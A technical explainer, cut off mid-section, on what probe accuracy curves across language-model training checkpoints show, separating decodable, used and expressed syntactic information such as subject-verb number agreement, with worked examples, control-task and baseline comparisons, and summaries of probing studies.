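# Decodable versus used syntactic information in probe trajectories over training

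## What does a probe curve over training show?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words that may come next in a text. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights over many thousands of steps, and at some point the network starts to produce verbs that agree with their subjects, though nobody programs grammar into it. To date this change, researchers save copies of the weights during training and examine each one. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a grammatical property from the network's internal states. Probe accuracy usually climbs early in training and then flattens. The climb may show when the network begins to rely on a piece of syntax, or only when a classifier can recover that syntax from the network's internal states.

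### From a prefix to a verb

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a model receives ordinary text and computes a probability for each token from the tokens before it. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Each update uses a batch of text and is called a training step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step.

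Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. In transformers, the design behind virtually all modern language models according to Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, researchers also call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the hidden state at "cabinet" is all that the final operation has to work with. That operation is the readout, or unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the score of a token *v* as the dot product of the hidden state *h* with that token's row:

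score(*v*) = *h* · *w*(*v*)

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" therefore depends on the sign of a single number:

*h* · (*w*(are) − *w*(is))

Training changes the hidden state and the readout rows alike, so this number can flip between two checkpoints for either reason.

### Why agreement makes a test of syntax

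An English present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, give the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Here "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that has the opposite number from the subject. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" gives the right verb after "The key", but it gives the wrong one whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor, as in "The keys to the cabinet". Choosing the right verb requires finding the head of the subject, which depends on how the words group into phrases.

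Sentences with attractors are a small minority of ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues trained one network on only the nouns of Wikipedia sentences, in order, and it still predicted the number of the verb correctly about 95% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the version given only common nouns erred in 46.4% of cases. An LSTM (an older recurrent design) given every word before the verb and trained directly to predict the verb's number erred in 6.5% of those cases with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. A high overall agreement score is therefore weak evidence of syntax, and most of the evidence comes from sentences with attractors.

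Even in sentences with attractors, a model can choose the right verb by using some shortcuts. For example, a model that always agrees with the first noun would correctly choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Pairs of prefixes such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy", a pattern Linzen and colleagues also used, rule out this shortcut because the next verb agrees with "toys" after "of" but with "boy" after "that".

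Researchers test a model's output by giving it a sentence prefix and comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes this method for models that had learned only to predict the next word. Stricter versions use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, pair "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinet" and count the pair as correct only if "is" is more probable after the singular prefix and "are" after the plural one. Scoring the sentences separately would overrate a model that always favours the same verb, because it would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs. The early checkpoints that Yao and colleagues tested have this fixed preference.

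### Fitting a probe at every checkpoint

Minimal pairs test the output. To look at what precedes it, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for studying a network layer by layer. For agreement, the procedure runs as follows. A researcher collects many prefixes, labels each with the number of its subject, runs them through one checkpoint without altering its weights, and stores the hidden states at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then fits a classifier to the stored vectors, here in the form given by Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*:

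p(*y* | *h*) = softmax(*W*(*h* − *h̄*) + *b*)

Here *y* is the label, singular or plural, and *h̄* is the average hidden state in the training examples. Training the probe adjusts only the probe's own parameters, the matrix *W* and the vector *b*. With two labels, the probe amounts to one direction in the space of hidden states, and it predicts "plural" when *h* lies beyond a threshold along that direction. Its accuracy on held-out sentences is one point on the curve. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint gives the other points, and together they form the probe trajectory.

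A probe curve can show learning only if the classifier is too weak to score near its maximum on an untrained model. In a pilot study for *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that multi-layer classifiers scored far above linear ones, in some cases close to the best scores of all, even on a model with random weights. Linear probes have a milder form of this problem. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes for parts of speech already passed 60% on the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, on untrained models. They suspect that the probes had memorised labels for individual words, since even a random network gives each word a consistent vector. Raw accuracy therefore needs a baseline, such as accuracy on control tasks that give words arbitrary labels.

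### The first trajectories

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained ALBERT, a 12-million-parameter model whose layers share their weights, for one million steps. ALBERT is a masked language model, so it predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, unlike the models described above, which predict only forwards. The team fitted linear probes to single layers during training, on four tasks from a hand-annotated English corpus. Part-of-speech tagging and the labelling of constituents (phrases such as noun phrases) tested syntax, while coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic role labelling (who did what to whom) tested semantics.

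Scores on both syntactic tasks rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps and then fluctuated without further improvement. Semantic role labelling scores peaked at around 150,000 steps and then fell slightly. Two other models, BERT and ELECTRA, had similarly shaped curves. Layers near the output began with lower scores than those near the input, overtook them, and later declined, so when scores rise depends partly on which layer is probed.

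Chiang and colleagues described probing as a way to check whether a model's vectors "contain the knowledge required for the probing task". In their conclusion, they used a stronger verb, writing that "the model acquires semantic and syntactic knowledge simultaneously". They did not alter the vectors to see whether ALBERT's own predictions would change.

Liu and colleagues asked when during pretraining a model acquires various types of knowledge. They retrained RoBERTa, a masked model with 125 million parameters, for one million steps and kept about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus extra ones in the first 12,800. Their linguistic probes were linear classifiers for tasks such as tagging parts of speech, dividing sentences into chunks, and predicting grammatical links between words. For each curve, they recorded the step at which it reached 90, 95 or 97% of its best performance. For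 the linguistic probes, 97% of the overall improvement came within the first 20% of training, which they summarized as "linguistic knowledge is acquired fast". Factual and commonsense knowledge took longer, mostly more than half of training, and many reasoning tests showed no stable learning.

Two features of that study make its inference stronger than it first looks. First, Liu and colleagues define "knowledge" as information structured so that a simple classifier can extract it. Under that definition, a probe curve does date acquisition, but acquiring information doesn't imply that the model uses it. Second, the study includes a measurement that needs no trained classifier. BLiMP is a benchmark of minimal pairs, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and the model passes if it scores the grammatical sentence higher. RoBERTa reached the 97% mark on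 subject-verb agreement about as early as on the probing tasks, or earlier, but took 36% of training to reach it on the benchmark as a whole.

That match provides real but coarse support. The 97% mark shows when a curve nears its plateau, not when it began to rise, and the two curves measured different tasks. After the closely spaced early checkpoints, the rest are 20,000 steps apart, which could hide a lag of several thousand steps. The BLiMP score, like any output score, also shows only which sentence the model scores higher, not which internal information produced that result.

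Researchers still describe probe curves in terms of acquisition. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues followed BERT models from five random starting points over two million training steps. The released checkpoints began at step 20,000, when scores on many tasks had already stabilised, so the team trained 29 earlier checkpoints for each starting point. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the team reports that "syntactic knowledge is acquired rapidly after 0.5% of full training". Wang and colleagues object to inferring acquisition from probe curves in the ALBERT and RoBERTa studies. They argue that this inference implicitly assumes that changes in probe performance directly reflect the model's own learning, and that no one has independently validated this assumption.

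### Pythia, the shared test bed

The early studies had to pretrain their own models to get checkpoints from the first few thousand steps. Most later work uses Pythia, a suite of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research on training. It has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. All are next-token predictors like the one described above, and those that share a copy of the data were trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the random starting weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens and a full run about 300 billion. Pythia also keeps its readout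 separate from the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, so researchers can study the readout on its own.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs with new random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and probed them on seven tasks, parts of speech and syntactic dependencies among them. Scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000, and on most tasks then held steady, except in the smallest models. As shares of training those steps are 0.7% and 7%. The direction behind a level curve kept moving, however. The team measured the angle between the subspaces that probes picked out at successive checkpoints, and after step 10,000 it shrank gradually, to around 20 degrees by the end of training. A flat probe trajectory is thus compatible with a changing internal code.

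### Decodable, used, expressed

One can draw three curves over the same checkpoints for a single property, such as the grammatical number of the subject in "The keys to the cabinet".

A property is *decodable* at step *t* if a probe recovers it from that checkpoint's hidden states more accurately than the chosen baselines do. A probe trajectory plots decodability over training.

The subject's number is *expressed* at step *t* if the model gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, with "are" correct after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" correct after "The key to the cabinet". He and colleagues make the same distinction between information that is "available" to a probe and information that is "natively expressed". The two can differ because a probe learns its direction from the labels, while the model's choice between the verbs depends on the single direction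 *w*(are) − *w*(is).

It is *used* at step *t* if changing the property inside the hidden state changes the output in the way the property predicts: turn plural into singular, leave the rest alone, and the probability should move from "are" towards "is". Measuring this requires an intervention on the running model. Yao and colleagues apply the idea to chosen parts of a network. They run the singular prefix, overwrite the activity of those parts with their activity under the plural prefix, and record the gap *G* between the log probabilities of "is" and "are". Their score is

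(*G*(singular) − *G*(swapped)) / (*G*(singular) − *G*(plural))

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as replacing "key" with "keys" in the text. At a checkpoint so early that both prefixes give the same gap, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, which makes it harder to tell when the model starts using the information.

A model can also start using syntactic information before its minimal-pair score improves. If a checkpoint gives "is" a much higher probability than "are", changing the grammatical number encoded in its hidden state may shrink the gap without reversing it. The intervention would then have a measurable effect while the minimal-pair score stayed at zero.

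Comparing the curves also requires a rule for assigning each one an onset, the training step at which it is said to rise. Wang and colleagues find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the curve rises fastest per unit of log training step, and use the geometric mean of their steps. If every Pythia checkpoint is used, any curve that rises fastest between steps 512 and 1,000 gets an onset of about step 716, wherever in that interval the change took place. The 97% rule from the RoBERTa study would usually give a much later onset for the same curve.

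A probe trajectory shows when information becomes decodable during training, but it is contested whether that point can also be taken as the onset of use. Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that the difficulty arises because researchers train the model on its own task and only afterwards train the probe on the stored vectors, so the model's task plays no part in what the probe finds. Whether the model uses the same information is a separate empirical question at every checkpoint. The two onsets might coincide or be a few hundred steps apart, and the model might never use some of the properties that a probe can decode.

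## How can syntax be decodable but unused?

A probe can use whatever direction in the hidden state best predicts its labels, but at a given checkpoint the model's weights use only some directions. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) calls an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can extract it but the model does not rely on it. A spurious encoding of number can come from the words themselves, arise as a by-product of another computation, or lie along a direction that later computation does not use.

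### Number that comes with the word

The word "keys" is plural in every sentence, and a model has a fixed input vector for each token, so the state at "keys" differs from the state at "key" even before the first layer. With enough labelled nouns, a probe can learn which vectors belong to plurals, even if the model has learned no grammar. Lasri and colleagues expected this for nouns and verbs in BERT, and their linear probe removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer.

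To make a verb agree with its subject, a model must have the subject's number available at the position where it predicts the verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", that position is "cabinet", a singular noun, so the model has to transfer the plural information from "keys". A probe at the subject noun can reach 100% accuracy at a checkpoint where the model doesn't make this transfer.

The untrained models in the previous section showed this effect for parts of speech, and it also occurs for grammatical number. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), probes for grammatical number scored close to 100% on the decoders of Whisper, a speech recognition model, and still scored very high when the decoders had random weights. The effect was milder in *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), where probes on random versions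 of two multilingual models clearly beat always guessing the most frequent label but did far worse than probes on the trained versions.

Moving the probe to the last token of the prefix reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because attention in an untrained transformer already mixes traces of earlier words into later positions. He and colleagues fitted probes to the last hidden state of an untrained Pythia-6.9B, on tasks where chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy was 60% for prefixes like "The keys to the cabinet" and 73% for prefixes with a relative clause, like "The author that the senators admire". It was 86% for questions about which of two numbers is greater, although an untrained network has learned nothing about magnitude. He and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned a value for each number from its token, since the same numbers appeared in the training and test pairs.

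The value at step 0 is therefore the natural baseline for a probe trajectory, but even a rise above it may come from the word vectors. If training moves plural nouns closer together because they occur in similar contexts, the probe will score higher on nouns it was not fitted to, even if no number information passes from subject to verb.

### By-products of another computation

Ordinary training does not force a network to discard information its task does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a linguistic property useless for a task and then probing for it. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept the 102,452 in which both main clauses had a singular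 subject. Because subject number hardly varied in this set, it could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they drew an equally large sample from the whole collection, where subject number did vary.

They trained four sentence encoders on each set. One adds up word vectors (CBOW), and the other three are recurrent networks (BiLSTMs) that combine their states in different ways. They then trained a small neural classifier with 200 hidden units to predict subject number from the encoders' sentence vectors, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. The nouns in the classifier's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

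| Encoder | Number varies | Singular only | Number varies, random word vectors | Singular only, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 76.6% | 75.7% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| BiLSTM, average state | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 78.6% | 79.5% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| BiLSTM, last state | 81.5% | 78.9% | 69.1% | 68.8% |

Making the subject's number useless for the task lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points, and for one encoder accuracy rose. Results for tense and object number were similar. Much of the information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell by roughly 8 to 12 points but stayed well above chance, and again hardly depended on whether number was useful.

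The control was imperfect because the automatic labels used to build the singular-only set matched the benchmark's labels for subject number only about 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably remained. Other nouns in the sentences could still vary in number. A second experiment avoids both problems by using artificial strings. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* did not affect the answer, yet a probe could detect it far above chance. When the researchers shrank the network's state from 600 units towards 10, probe accuracy on *c* fell while task accuracy held steady, so spare capacity seems to be part of why irrelevant information survives.

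Unlike these encoders, a language model benefits from representing the subject's number, because it helps predict the next word whenever a present-tense verb follows. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a well-trained language model does not use number, but they do show that a probe can find information the task did not need.

Language models can also encode information that they don't use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested pretrained models on sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov process, in which an unobserved state generates each symbol. The latest symbol was nearly enough for a good prediction in one setting, while the other required evidence from a long stretch of context. Statistics based on the latest symbol alone were highly decodable in both settings, but the results suggest that the models did not use them when they needed the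 longer context. Similarly, in subject-verb agreement, the number of a non-subject noun such as "cabinet" is easy to decode at that noun, but a model has to avoid basing the verb form on it to get the verb right.

### Directions that later computation does not read

Information about grammatical number may reach the right token without affecting the verb. If singular and plural states differ only in directions orthogonal to *w*(are) − *w*(is), the direction that decides between the two verbs, a probe can separate the states perfectly while the readout gives both the same score difference between "are" and "is".

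An example in two dimensions makes this concrete. Let the last hidden state be (*x*, *y*), where *x* is always −0.4 and *y* is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. Let *w*(are) − *w*(is) have length 1 and point at an angle *a* to the *x*-axis. The score for "are" minus the score for "is" is then

*x* cos *a* + *y* sin *a*

and the model prefers "are" when this is positive. The fixed value of *x* acts as a standing preference for "is", of the kind that early checkpoints show.

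| Angle *a* | Score after plural | Score after singular | Effect of flipping *y* | Preferred verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | "is" both times |
| 10° | −0.22 | −0.57 | 0.35 | "is" both times |
| 30° | 0.15 | −0.85 | 1.00 | right both times |

A probe that reads the sign of *y* is always correct at all three angles. At 0°, grammatical number is perfectly decodable but unused. At 10°, it shifts the score. If "are" and "is" were the only options, "are" would get 45% of the probability after a plural subject and 36% after a singular one. Because "is" is still more likely in both cases, the model fails the minimal pair at 10°, but it passes at 30°.

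A model can begin to use number before its accuracy changes. Flipping *y* changes the score by 2 sin *a*, which grows smoothly from zero, but accuracy jumps only when sin *a* exceeds 0.4 cos *a*, at about 21.8°. Between 0° and that angle, the model uses number but still ranks "is" higher every time, so it gets half of the prefixes right, which is chance, and passes no minimal pair.

Accuracy can also change while the model's use of syntax stays the same. If the angle stays at 10° but the preference for "is" weakens, with *x* going from −0.4 to −0.1, the scores become 0.08 and −0.27. Both answers are now right, yet flipping *y* still changes the score by 0.35. A sudden improvement on minimal pairs may therefore only mean that a bias has weakened.

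The normalised intervention score from the previous section has a different limitation. In this example, it equals 1 at both 10° and 30° because flipping *y* reproduces the whole difference between the two prefixes, however small that difference is. The size of the shift therefore has to be reported as well.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simpler example of scores containing information that a wrong answer hides. Let a label *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's scores for the two answers be 0 and *Z* − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always chooses the first answer, even though the second score reveals the label exactly. The paper also reports Pythia-1.4B's scores on a non-syntactic task, recalling which item the prompt had paired with a name. Among the trials that the model got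 wrong, the median gap between the scores of the winning answer and the correct one fell from 2.94 at step 1,000 to 1.63 at step 143,000. This is only suggestive, because the set of wrong trials differed between the two checkpoints, but a count of right answers would not show the change.

He and colleagues say expression starts when the hidden state aligns with the readout, and they find early Pythia checkpoints where grammatical number is decodable before this alignment.

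Below the last layer, information can also go unused because of its position. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count squares and rectangles in simple images. They copied patch states from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed to match. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' states no longer changed the answer. The likely reason, which they present as preliminary, is that attention had stopped carrying information from the patches to the token that produces the answer. Similarly, the plural could remain decodable at "keys" many layers after attention has copied it to the position where the model predicts the verb.

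Removing or changing a probe's own direction gives more direct evidence. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) did this for a recurrent network that solves Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. Many task variables were linearly decodable, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones, and far less than replacing the whole state. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), category relations were linearly decodable in all four language models tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions encoding these relations often only weakly affected the model's word predictions.

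Such a weak effect does not prove that the model ignores the property. The model may hold a second copy elsewhere in the state, or the probe's direction may be a poor one for a property the model does use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found this second problem with ordinary least-squares probes, which decoded their target well along directions that failed under intervention. Sampling noise may cause this by giving irrelevant directions a slight correlation with the target, but in a toy transformer the failure persisted even when the probe was fitted to every possible input. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions close to those from distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction along which swapping activations between two inputs best changes the output. A property can therefore look unused because of how the probe was fitted.

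### Used but not linearly coded

Conversely, a linear probe can miss a property that affects the output. Suppose that in a middle layer plural subjects give the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular subjects give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly. The next layer can still use four simple threshold units to compute |*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|, which is 2 for every plural state and −2 for every singular one.

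Lasri and colleagues argue that a property must be extractable for a model to use it. This is true if any decoder counts, since the output cannot depend on information that the state lacks. But a linear probe can still miss grammatical number that the model uses in the middle layers. The readout from the last hidden state is itself linear, so if a model always ranks a single pair of verbs such as "are" and "is" correctly, then *w*(are) − *w*(is) is already a perfect linear probe for number in those sentences.

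Some trained models encode information in ways that linear probes read poorly. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), linear probes did worse than small neural networks at reading linguistic features from the same number of dimensions in BERT. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. Of 72 combinations of model and task, 62 were readable through the model's own readout or a lightly adjusted version of it. Another 5 were readable only by a nonlinear probe, and 5 by none of the decoders tried. However, adding a vector shows only that a changed state can produce an answer, and the unmodified model may produce it in a different way.

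Huang and Chang found a similar mismatch in the middle layers of their counting model, where copying an object's patch changed the predicted count even though probes decoded the count from it poorly. With 75 training images for each of ten counts, the probes may have had too little data. Copying a patch also copies everything else the patch contains, so the changed prediction may not come from a stored count.

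More powerful decoders are not a safe remedy, especially for dating when a network learns to use syntax. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examined maps that translate hidden states into the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, so that researchers can swap those variables and check the output. Nonlinear maps gave near-perfect results throughout training, even at checkpoints where the network itself performed poorly, so their results cannot show when the network learned the task. Linear maps followed the network's performance more closely, but even they sometimes exceeded it, which suggests that a map can learn the task by itself.

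### Probe scores and grammar tests in finished models

If models usually used the syntax that probes can decode, models with better probe scores should do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this in 32 fully trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, including four sizes of Pythia. They trained three kinds of linear probe on parsed newspaper sentences to recover dependency trees rather than grammatical number. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the probe score is the share of these links recovered. The test score is accuracy on the BLiMP minimal pairs.

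Across the 32 models, probe scores barely predicted test scores. A model that scored 10 points higher on the structural probe, the best known of the three probes, scored on average 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. That slope was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.117), and the probe explained about 5% of the variation between models. For subject-verb agreement alone, the slope was slightly negative and the probe explained less than 1% of the variation. Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "herself" with what they refer to, showed a significant link. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that link, because a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, another of the 13 phenomena.

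They also compared the two measurements sentence by sentence in four of the hardest sets of minimal pairs. One set has sentences such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", paired with a version ending in "donates". For each pair, they recorded whether the probe recovered the link between "guests" and "donate" and whether the model preferred the right verb. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed in roughly 40 to 60% of cases for most models. Unrelated outcomes would disagree about as often. For example, if the probe and the model each succeeded on 60% of sentences independently, they would disagree on 48%. Only 8 of the 67 sets in BLiMP had at least five models whose probes recovered significantly more links in the sentences the model got right.

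The result is weaker evidence against the use of syntax than it may seem. A model can choose "donate" because "guests" is plural, without a full dependency tree in its hidden states, and a probe for number might track its choices much better than a probe for the tree. Most models also scored well on most phenomena, which leaves little variation to explain. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, so they did not test whether any model used the links that the probes found.

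A probe trained on grammaticality comes closer to what minimal pairs measure. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that in small models, such probes picked the grammatical sentence up to 13.4% less often than the models' own probabilities did. The gap narrowed with model size, and in some larger models the probes led by 6.9%. The relation between what is decodable and what is expressed therefore varies with model size, and a comparison across fully trained models combines models of different sizes.

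Comparing finished models also doesn't show how the two measures change during one model's training. For example, model A might go from 30% to 80% on a probe and from 50% to 84% on minimal pairs, while model B goes from 30% to 85% and from 50% to 82%. Both scores rise together within each model, but the finished model with the better probe score does worse on minimal pairs. The two measures can therefore correlate closely during each model's training even if they don't correlate across finished models. Even a close correlation during training wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes, because almost everything a model learns improves with training.

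Such a comparison does rule out a fixed conversion between the two scores, so we can't infer from a probe score of 80% at some checkpoint how well that checkpoint would do on minimal pairs. The sentence-level mismatches are more direct evidence about a single model, since each comes from one set of weights. But those weights are from the end of training, so we can't tell from them which of the two abilities came first.

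## What do control tasks correct in a rising probe curve?

A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with each word. When its accuracy rises between two checkpoints, the hidden states may encode more syntax, or the words may only have become easier to tell apart. Control tasks measure how well the same kind of probe does when it can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

### How control labels work

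Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pair a real task, such as part-of-speech tagging, with a control task that has the same inputs and the same set of labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word gets that tag in every sentence. If "keys" is assigned the adverb tag, every "keys" in the corpus is labeled an adverb. They draw each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data, so always guessing the most common tag works about equally well on both tasks.

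To predict control-task labels, a probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and have learned the label for that word, since grammar doesn't help. Its best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word also occurred in the training sentences, plus whatever it gets by chance on the rest.

Dependency edge prediction needs a different kind of control task. The probe picks out the word that each word depends on, so the label is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assign each word one of three rules: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

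They then train two probes of the same design on the same hidden states, one for each task, and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They took hidden states from the first contextual layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model, and trained the probes on about 40,000 annotated sentences. The simplest probe was linear for parts of speech and bilinear for dependency edges, which require comparing two vectors. The others were small neural networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

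| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

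On parts of speech, the three probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network probes learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Their extra tenth of a point may come from this ability rather than from finding more information in ELMo. The linear probe also has this problem to some extent, since it gets 71% of the arbitrary tags right.

Dependency edges are harder to judge because the neural network probes beat the bilinear probe by three to five points on them. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that a bilinear function misses some information about syntactic trees, and they accept that a researcher may sometimes prefer the less selective probe.

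Selectivity also depends on the probe's size and training. With only 10 hidden units, the one-layer network still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity, though it was then the most popular way to restrain probes. A probe trajectory therefore needs the same probe design and amount of probe training data at every checkpoint, or the curve will partly reflect changes in the probe.

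### From one score to a curve

Suppose a probe for some syntactic property scores 0.88 at one checkpoint and 0.93 at the next, while its control accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Raw accuracy rises by 0.05, but selectivity rises by 0.15, from 0.08 to 0.23. Two thirds of the rise in selectivity comes from the fall in control accuracy.

With a checkpoint added on either side, the two curves also have different onsets. The numbers are invented:

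| Step | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| 512 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Raw accuracy rises fastest between steps 256 and 512, and selectivity between steps 512 and 1,000. Under the steepest-rise rule, the onset is the geometric mean of the two steps on either side of the fastest rise, which is step 362 for raw accuracy and step 716 for selectivity.

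The main change between steps 512 and 1,000 is that words became harder to identify from the hidden state, so the later date isn't necessarily the better one. The probe is less likely to rely on memorised words at step 1,000, but this doesn't show that syntactic information arrived in that interval. One has to plot the real and control curves separately to see which moved.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they compared trained and untrained layers. On an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors, the linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, with a selectivity of 20.6. On ELMo's second layer, the probe there tagged 96.6% correctly, with a selectivity of 31.4. Training appears to have barely changed accuracy while raising selectivity considerably. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer can't rely as much on word identity and must use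 something the layer learned.

Subtracting control accuracy may not remove all of the real accuracy that comes from memorising, because arbitrary labels are harder to learn than real ones. Plural nouns tend to resemble each other in the hidden state, so a probe can learn "plural" for a whole cluster of words at once, but it has to learn each control label separately. A probe could therefore score 0.93 on the real task entirely from the words themselves and still have a control accuracy of only 0.70. Ruling this out requires other baselines.

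### Guessing, random weights and words alone

The lowest baseline is majority-class accuracy, the score for always predicting the most common label. If two thirds of the verbs in a test set are plural, a probe that always predicts "plural" scores 67% without using its input.

Probing an untrained model measures what a probe can extract from random weights, and probing the words alone measures what it can do without context. Voita and Titov (2020) measured both for ELMo in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. For the word-only scores, they probed ELMo's trained input vectors. For the untrained version, they kept those vectors and randomised all the layers above. The table gives accuracy for the word vectors and for the first layer above them. The last two tasks are naming the type of a phrase and naming the relation between two linked words.

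| Task | Words alone | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Phrase type | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Dependency relation | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |

For dependency relations, the probe scores 13.1 points higher on the trained layer than on the words alone, but 9.4 of those points can be obtained with random weights. A layer with random weights still puts information about neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe learns to use it. For phrase types, random weights provide only 1.7 of 10.5 points, so a high score on that task is much better evidence that the model learned something.

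The untrained model in a Pythia trajectory has random word vectors as well as random layers above them, unlike the one in Voita and Titov's comparison. Separating what the word vectors learn from what the layers learn requires a words-only score at each later checkpoint.

Words can be represented without their context in more than one way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared multilingual BERT with two such sets of word vectors. For English parts of speech, BERT provided 0.41 bits more information than randomly initialized vectors trained only on the tagging data, but only 0.16 bits more than fastText vectors, which are trained on large amounts of text. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did no better than fastText on parts of speech.

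Subtracting a words-only score can also hide real progress. Consider a layer that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love" and has discarded the identity of all the others. A probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the words, although the layer contains exactly the information that the words lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the word vector *B* to both probes:

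score of a probe on [*B*, *h*] − score of a probe on [*B*, 0]

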